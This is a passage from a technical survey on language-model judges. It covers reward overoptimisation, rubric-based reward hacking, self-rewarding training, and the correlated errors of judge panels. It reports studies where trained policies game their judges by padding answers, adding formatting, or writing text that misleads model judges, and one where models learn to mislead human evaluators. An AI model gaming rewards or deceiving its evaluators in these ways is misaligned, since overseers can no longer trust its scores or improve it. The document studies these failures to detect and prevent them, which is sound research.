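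Checking the judge against human judgments before training does not remove the ambiguity, because the check covers only the answers the policy writes at that time. Suppose the judge overrates confident answers with invented statistics, and the policy starts out writing one such answer in a hundred. The flaw will hardly affect the agreement rate. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score well because they are good or because the judge overrates them. By the end, a third of the answers might contain invented statistics, and the judge's error rate will then be much higher even though the judge has not changed.

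Selecting answers with a judge can have this effect even without training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them without running them. When one program per problem was picked at random, the judge accepted about 47% and 27% passed the tests. When the judge picked from all 16, it accepted about 88% of its picks, but only 29% passed.

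A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers also does not reliably predict how well it will train a policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, scores were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scale may have helped by separating answers that would otherwise have tied. However, the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, came from the same model family as the training judge, so part of that advantage could be circular.

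### Reward overoptimisation and self-rewarding models

Researchers studied this problem in reward models before model judges became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained policies on the scores of a second, imperfect reward model (the proxy) and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

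They found that a simple curve described the gold score in reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Training beyond that point makes the policy worse by the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as this stage, in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

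A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve a policy's gold score at a given distance from that point. Larger policies gained less from training but overoptimised by about as much as smaller ones.

DPO can also overoptimise, even though it does not train against a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits the GPT-4 win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

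In self-rewarding training, one model is both the judge and the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B score its own answers, trained it on the resulting preferences with DPO, and repeated the process three times. The final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an earlier GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard. The leaderboard's judge was GPT-4 Turbo, so the result was not fully circular. But *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports limited improvement from this kind of self-judging and suggests that weak models in particular may not produce reliable preference data.

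### Training against a rubric judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's improvement depended on its training judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

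A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel both marked the policy's answers to the same 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at "newly credited" criteria, which the training judge had marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the panel unanimously rejected:

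$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 50 points and the whole panel rejects 20 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
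|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The later training under the weak judge achieved little by the panel's scores, even if the exploitation rate rose partly because genuine improvements were running out and left mostly mistakes among the new credits. In medicine, the panel's score for the weak judge's policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the weak judge's own score kept rising. The exploitation rate climbed by a similar amount with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

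The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. It also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provided a check with different questions and criteria. The starting model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say this drop erased a quarter of the gain, though their published scores imply about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. Even training with the weak judge therefore produced a real gain by this measure, but that judge's scores did not show when to stop.

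Comparing the two training judges with human experts would have given little warning of the difference between them. On macro-F1, a 100-point measure that weights passes and fails equally, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both. Those tests used answers from older GPT-4 models, so they do not show how well either judge would have agreed with experts on the trained policies' answers.

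The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on the same measure, no better than GPT-OSS-120B. The 15% to 28% of new credits that they rejected under the strong judge may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good judges rather than exploitation. This explanation fits the weak judge less well, because its exploitation rate rose during training. Each configuration was trained only once, so the exact figures could differ in a repeat.

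### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A more accurate judge does not help with qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model on 500 questions. A panel of three models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubrics, but chose the starting model on 78.4% when judging without them.

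The ratings without rubrics show what had changed. Each is an average on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could be misleading, irrelevant or padded.

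A policy trained on such a rubric scores higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem disappeared.

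The prompt for judging without rubrics may have exaggerated the reversal. It included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. No physicians compared the two sets of answers, so it is unclear which verdict people would agree with. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

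This weakness also matters for Bhattarai and colleagues' study, which used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge for both training and evaluation. This judge agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel about 90% of the time, so it may be relatively hard to exploit through marking errors. But even a judge that applied their rubrics perfectly could have rewarded answers that got worse in ways the rubrics did not cover.

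### Self-play on mathematics questions

With an answer key, researchers can measure how far a judge's scores differ from the correct results. In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K several times each, then judged its answers without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou checked the results against an answer key that was not used in training or judging.

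Averaged over three training runs, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 72% to 94% after two rounds, but true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou required answers in a format that suppressed reasoning, which left the policy with many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. If *c* is the policy's accuracy, *f* the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and *m* the rate at which it rejects right ones, then

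$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-c)f - cm \leq 1-c$$

When the model's accuracy was 20%, the judge could overstate it by up to 80 percentage points, and did overstate it by 74. When the model could reason normally, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge slightly understated accuracy even after training.

The effect also varied between runs of the same experiment. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed pass rates rising without a matching gain in accuracy. The other two showed no significant inflation, so one training run without inflation does not prove that a judge is safe to train against.

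When Zhou had the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. However, the judge must be able to solve the question itself, and its mistakes carry over, as the title of *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) indicates. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which most alignment questions do not have.

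### Why new prompts do not break the circle

Testing on unseen questions, as Bhattarai and colleagues did, does not correct errors in the judge. None of Zhou's test questions appeared in training, yet the judge accepted most of the wrong answers to them.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case discovered by accident. Qwen3-4B was trained on HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the correct one. During training, GPT-4o's accuracy scores for the model on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, suddenly jumped from about 5% to about 95%. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

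Matching the reference text is a crude test because a correct answer can use different words. But Su also found that the policy had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. Reformatting the starting model's answers similarly, without changing their content, raised its score from 5.3% to 17.3%. Running the judge five times on the trained policy's answers gave almost the same score each time, so random error did not explain the policy's score.

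This happened in only one of 16 training runs. Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and has not seen the problem again. But Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so its scores alone would not reveal another exploit.

### How soon exploitation begins

A short pilot run may end before a policy discovers the judge's weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge to study when a policy would find them, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary judge scored each answer, and the policy received a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. The ordinary score served as the reference for quality.

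They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the rewarded score had pulled away from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, with onsets ranging from step 68 to 478.

Within each dataset, hacking began sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and policies took over 450 steps to exploit it. A bias that looks harmless because it usually accompanies good answers may therefore be the first one a policy exploits.

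A standard benchmark with a model judge can miss the resulting damage. After training with the self-praise bonus, one policy's score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, fell from 31.7% to 23.7%. Its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3% to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shared some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

### Judges as parts of the systems they evaluate

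Circularity can also affect a whole field. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* describes how this could happen in information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers first show that a judge's assessments of existing systems match people's. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, such as to reorder search results or filter training data. The original validation did not cover these systems, so the judge may give them higher scores for matching its own preferences. If developers use those scores to choose what to build next, worse systems can spread.

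*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, illustrates the problem using BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score whether or not its results were useful.

Dietz does not claim that the gains from using judges inside systems are false. When a model judge reordered the results of several entries to a 2024 retrieval competition, the results improved according to human assessors. People also confirmed gains from a second judge, which scored several criteria. In alignment research, *LLJ Cards* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues, who trained a model on feedback from a language model but had people measure its win rate and harmlessness. These evaluations avoided circularity because people provided the final verdicts.

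A gain can also hold up under an outside model judge. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes improving a research agent's prompt without changing the model's weights. On 12 new tasks, the gain was 0.069 with judges from the provider used in development and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Claude had matched one researcher's blind labels on 48 items at least as well as the original judge had.

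Dietz recommends four conditions for using a judge: independence from the system, narrow questions instead of one overall score, human-made reference material that a model cannot guess, and fresh human checks in every evaluation cycle. Mahmoud and colleagues' results point to a risk with narrow questions, which is that a rubric can direct attention away from whatever it omits.

Human judgment is harder to build into a system than another model judge, but models can learn to exploit it too. Zhou cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators.

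### Comparing two judges during training

An author can look for overoptimisation by scoring the policy throughout training with both the training judge and a held-out judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for scoring every training answer.

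On new medical questions with new rubrics, the policy's scores from both Claude and GPT-4o-mini rose at first. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and were lower by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's scores fell about 22 points from their peak.

The difference between two judges' scores at any one time is weak evidence of hacking, because one judge may simply be stricter. In the medical run, GPT-4o-mini's scores were already 29 points higher than Claude's before the gap widened to 44. But a fixed difference in strictness can't make one judge's curve fall while the other's rises. If a judge always scores 20 points too low, its whole curve shifts down without changing direction.

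| Training judge's score | Held-out judge's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The policy improved, or it exploits an error that both judges share |
| Rises | Stays flat | The policy is learning the training judge's preferences, or the held-out judge cannot detect further improvement |
| Rises | Falls | The policy is overoptimised, or the held-out judge is becoming biased against its new style |

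Judging only the final policy can hide a decline during training. On HealthBench, the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge finished well above its starting model, even though it had been getting worse since step 200. Testing the final models with other judges is still useful for comparing methods. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) used two judges that had provided no training signal, and the methods' win rates kept their order in seven of eight comparisons.

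1. Choose a held-out judge before training, using the provenance check to rule out links with the policy's training data. Fix the test questions and the baseline's answers.
2. Save the starting model and regular checkpoints, and continue for as long as the final training run will last.
3. Have both judges score the same answers from every checkpoint. For a win rate, compare every checkpoint with the same baseline answers.
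4. If training used a rubric, have the held-out judge also compare the answers without it. A second judge with the same rubric will not notice qualities that the rubric leaves out.
5. Plot both scores against training steps, with confidence intervals, and look for the point at which their directions separate. Repeat the training run if possible, since hacking may appear in some runs and not others.
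6. Collect blind human verdicts on answers from the starting model, the held-out judge's best checkpoint and the final checkpoint. These can show whether the held-out judge's own errors changed during training.

If the author uses the held-out judge to choose the best checkpoint, that judge becomes part of development. The author should then use people or another unrelated judge for the reported result, with questions that were not used to make the choice. Otherwise, the reported score may be too high because the author picked the checkpoint that this judge happened to overrate most.

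## Adding a second judge or a panel

A common response to doubts about one judge is to add more. An author can repeat the evaluation with a judge from another model family, or have several judges vote on each comparison. Either approach helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each pick the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them happen to err on the same comparison:

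$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If three judges each err on 20% of comparisons, independently of one another, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 10.4%. If they always err on the same comparisons, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the extra judges add cost without improving accuracy. Real panels have error rates somewhere in between.

A panel can make fewer errors than a single judge without giving a much more accurate win rate, because its judges may all favour the same side. In an earlier example, a judge with error rates of 10% against the policy and 30% in its favour gave a win rate of 60% to a policy no better than its baseline. A majority vote of three such judges, with independent errors, would lower those error rates to 2.8% and 21.6%. Agreement with people would rise from 80% to 88%, but the win rate would fall only to 59.4%. With nine such judges,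 it would still be about 55%.

### Evidence that panels track people better

The best-known case for panels is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which tested a panel of smaller models from different families on six datasets of question answering and Chatbot Arena conversations. The panel's pooled verdicts agreed with human judgments more closely than GPT-4's did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Pooling also reduced the effect of judges favouring their own answers. This is expected, since most of the panel is judging another model's answers.

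Several later results point the same way. Zhang and colleagues adjusted judges' ratings towards a consensus to reduce self-preference. The consensus of their ten judges by itself correlated at 0.89 with human scores, compared with an average of 0.65 for the individual judges. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best of the three. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations for checking online shopping data outperformed each of its members.

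A panel looks better when compared with its average judge than with its best one. On one task in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average of all the judges scored 0.58, while the best single judge scored 0.63. Weighting the judges with a regression raised the panel's score to 0.65, and choosing a different jury for each item did better still. An unweighted panel can do worse than its best judge even when the judges' errors are independent. For example, if one judge errs 10% of the time and two others each err 30% of the time, their majority vote errs 13.2% of the time.

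An author rarely knows in advance which judge is best. *Who Judges the Judge?* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary stuck to its source and one of the weakest of whether it was complete. Without human labels for the task, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge.

Averaging the scores of several judges cannot remove an error they all share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that scored ten models' diagnoses of 300 patients. The researchers compared the jury's scores with 300 scores from expert panels and found good agreement overall, but the jury was consistently stricter. They could correct for this only because they had the experts' scores.

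### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated measurements contain. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the effective number of judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

With uncorrelated errors, nine judges count as nine. With perfectly correlated errors, they count as one.

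*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above $1/\bar{\rho}$, or about 2.6.

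The panel matched the majority human label on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge did so on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time if their errors had been independent.

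Kohli found the same problem when the judges compared open-ended answers instead of classifying sentences. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the nine judges were equivalent to two independent ones. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined two model families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* found clearly lower correlations between families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but even at 0.34, 21 judges would be equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

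In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that leading models share even more of their errors. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and five small open models on RewardBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset focused on safety. The mixed panel in the table adds three Gemini models to these eight.

| Dataset | Panel | Error correlation | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
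|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 92% | 93.3% |
| RewardBench | Five small open models | 0.20 | 66% | 70.5% |
| RewardBench | Mixed panel of 11 | 0.19 | 78% | 91.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.60 | 71% | 68.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Five small open models | 0.29 | 65% | 69.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mixed panel of 11 | 0.25 | 67% | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, GPT, Claude and Grok made few mistakes, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Taking a majority vote therefore improved accuracy very little there, and on the safety data the vote was less accurate than the three judges were on average. The safety results come from only 300 pairs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

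The table also shows that independence between judges is not worth pursuing for its own sake. On RewardBench, the three leading models beat the mixed panel, even though the mixed panel's errors were much less correlated. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of judges does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, looked for panels that improve both effective size and accuracy. They began with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with judges whose errors were more distinctive. This raised the panel's effective size by 25% to 56%, but its accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they added ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. Finding such swaps requires human labels.

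On three language tasks, the full set of 32 judges reproduced the range of human opinion on each item about as well as labels from two to four randomly chosen people, and adding more judges of the same kind would have barely helped. Varying how the judges work may help more. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels whose members used different prompts and rating scales, as well as different models, had less bias than panels that varied only the model.

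Significance tests that treat every vote as independent are also overconfident when judges' errors are correlated. If ten judges vote on 100 comparisons, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 comparisons. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench in repeated samples of this size. In the worst-affected category, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each comparison as one observation found one in 52%. The preferred answers were better, so the extra positive results were not false, but the same overconfidence could make a chance difference look like an alignment gain. A win rate on AlpacaEval is based on 805 questions, however many judges vote on each one.

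### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Authors sometimes present agreement between judges as evidence that the judges are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested that inference with 42 judges, including fine-tuned variants, on two benchmarks in Indian languages. Their most informative results come from 1,182 answers to everyday questions, which five of the judges and three people scored. They measured agreement between pairs of judges, between a judge and a person, and between pairs of people, reported below as correlations.

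| Criterion | Judge and judge | Judge and person | Person and person | Judge–person agreement as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as closely as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. An author who had only the first two figures might wrongly conclude that the judges could stand in for people. Judges can agree with each other because they share an idea of a good answer that people do not hold. In the other benchmark, on community health, Mukherjee and colleagues describe questions on which judges rewarded medical completeness while people cared more about cost, access to care and reassurance.

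Judges' ratings came much closer to people's on task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify. But this is only one criterion, and the line between verifiable and subjective is not obvious. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, although many would expect them to be checkable. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement also varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

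The health benchmark includes the task most like a win rate, in which judges and people chose the better of two answers. On 2,430 pairs, the average kappa was 0.445 between judges but 0.128 between judges and people. The dataset does not identify individual raters, so we can't tell how well people agreed with each other. If they also agreed poorly, some of the gap would be due to the difficulty of the task.

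All the correlations in the table compare individuals with individuals. An average of several people's ratings, like a majority vote, is easier to match than one person's rating, so using it would make the judge look better. On task quality, the judges' correlation rises from 0.418 with individual raters to 0.519 with the average of all three. The correlation between two people is only 0.474, so the judges would appear to outperform humans. A fair test leaves one person out, as Calderon and colleagues' does, and compares both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

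Mukherjee and colleagues used this fair test to see how much averaging several judges would help. They report the results as angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of each angle approximates their correlation.

| Criterion | One judge | Average of five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
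| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

They emphasise that no panel of these judges, however large, would reach the human level on the two subjective criteria. But averaging five judges closed most of the gap, and the remainder is small, which favours panels. The comparison is generous to the panel, though, because it sets an average of five judges against one person, and an average of five people would be a harder standard to meet. The figures for unlimited judges show that further averaging would add little, because averaging removes only the errors that the judges do not share.

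Increasing agreement among judges can reduce their agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues' method estimates each judge's self-preference from the judge's own answer. When they retrained it without that information, the judges' ratings moved even closer together, but their average correlation with human scores was 0.51, down from 0.65 with no adjustment.

Anyone who selects judges by comparing them with other judges risks choosing ones that share the same bias. DeShong and colleagues favoured two local judges for their dental hygiene tutor because, on six of seven measures, those judges agreed with two commercial models about as well as the commercial models agreed with each other. They acknowledge that all of these judges could share a bias. One commercial judge also reported hallucinations that no other judge reported. Experts would need to grade the answers to determine whether these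 were false alarms or real errors that the other judges missed.

### Training can exploit errors that judges share

The studies above used judges on answers that nobody had optimised to score well with them. Training a model against a judge pushes it towards whatever that judge overrates, and a second judge may overrate the same things.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge in place of people and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, while others scored immediately. Both kinds agreed closely with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason, and 0.86 and 0.89 for reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

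Despite these similar figures, the judges produced very different results in training. Liu and colleagues trained three policies against the judges. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it, so the policy's reward rose towards the maximum while its score from the reference judge fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the hacking. With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose as well, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

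Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They found that the policy had learned to write text that misled model judges instead of doing what users asked, so the rising scores did not mean better answers. Rewriting the reference judge's prompt to guard against this did not help.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, which has different questions, uses GPT-4.1 as its judge and compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. In creative writing, it scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a pairwise judge reached 86.2% on those and 90.8% in creative writing. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that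 model judges on this benchmark family are weak. Its program gave every question the same irrelevant response and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so Liu and colleagues' result does not show that a judge from an unrelated developer would have made the same mistake. The other two policies also did worse on the benchmark. Still, many readers would have taken a high score from a different judge, on different questions and in a different format, as independent confirmation. Reading a few outputs would have exposed the problem.

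*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that errors a policy learned from one judge also misled judges from other families. Zhou had found the same in the self-play experiments on school mathematics.

Using several judges during training helps, but only up to a point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models had been pretrained separately. Some reward hacking remained because all the models shared some errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgments of several models improved at first. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on GSM8K fell, as had happened with a single judge.

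### What a second judge can establish

Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement. When they choose opposite answers, at least one of them differs from the human verdict. If they disagree on 20% of comparisons, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more of the comparisons. Agreement sets no upper limit on their error rates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point mathematically for larger panels, where disagreement reveals errors specific to some judges but not an error they all share.

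Suppose the original judge gives a policy a win rate of 62% and an unrelated judge gives it 50%. If the second judge is competent at the task, the gain came from the first judge's preferences and the author should not claim it. The author has to check that competence separately, because a judge that picks at random will also give every policy about 50%. A small set of comparisons with clear human verdicts is enough to rule out random picking, but a judge that passes this check may still miss a subtle improvement.

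If the win rate is also 62% with the second judge, the author can largely rule out explanations specific to the first judge, such as self-preference or preference leakage, provided the provenance check found no link between the second judge and the policy. Both judges could still share a bias, such as one toward long or confident answers.

Authors should choose the judges before seeing any results and publish each judge's win rate as well as the panel's, since a majority vote can hide that one judge's win rate showed no improvement. They should also have people check some of the comparisons on which the judges agreed. Checking only the disputed ones would cost less, but it would miss errors that all the judges share, including in panels like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used to detect exploitation. If a panel were unanimous on 80% of AlpacaEval's 805 questions and wrong on 9% of those,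 as Kohli's panel was, checking only the disputed questions would miss about 58 errors.

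## Correcting a win rate for judge error

An author who has collected human verdicts to check a judge can also use them to correct the win rate the judge produced. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies that correction to model judges.

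The correction needs a calibration set, meaning comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. Treating the human verdicts as correct and leaving ties aside, the author estimates two rates:

- Sensitivity ($q_1$) is how often the judge prefers the policy when people do.
- Specificity ($q_0$) is how often the judge prefers the baseline when people do.

Let θ be the rate at which people would prefer the policy, and *p* the judge's win rate. In this notation, the earlier formula for a judge's win rate becomes:

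$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = \theta\,(q_0+q_1-1) + (1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In an earlier example, a judge recognised 90% of the policy's wins and 70% of the baseline's, and gave the policy a win rate of 60% although it was no better than the baseline. The corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%. Without the correction, this judge's win rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

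Statisticians call the denominator Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies random error in the win rate. The judge in the earlier kappa example had a *J* of 0.14, so a chance change of 1 point in its win rate would move the corrected rate by about 7 points.

### Uncertainty from both sets of data

The corrected rate depends on a sample of test questions and on estimated error rates, and both add uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance is

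$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of test comparisons. In the calibration set, people preferred the policy in $m_1$ comparisons and the baseline in $m_0$. The published interval also includes slight adjustments for small samples.

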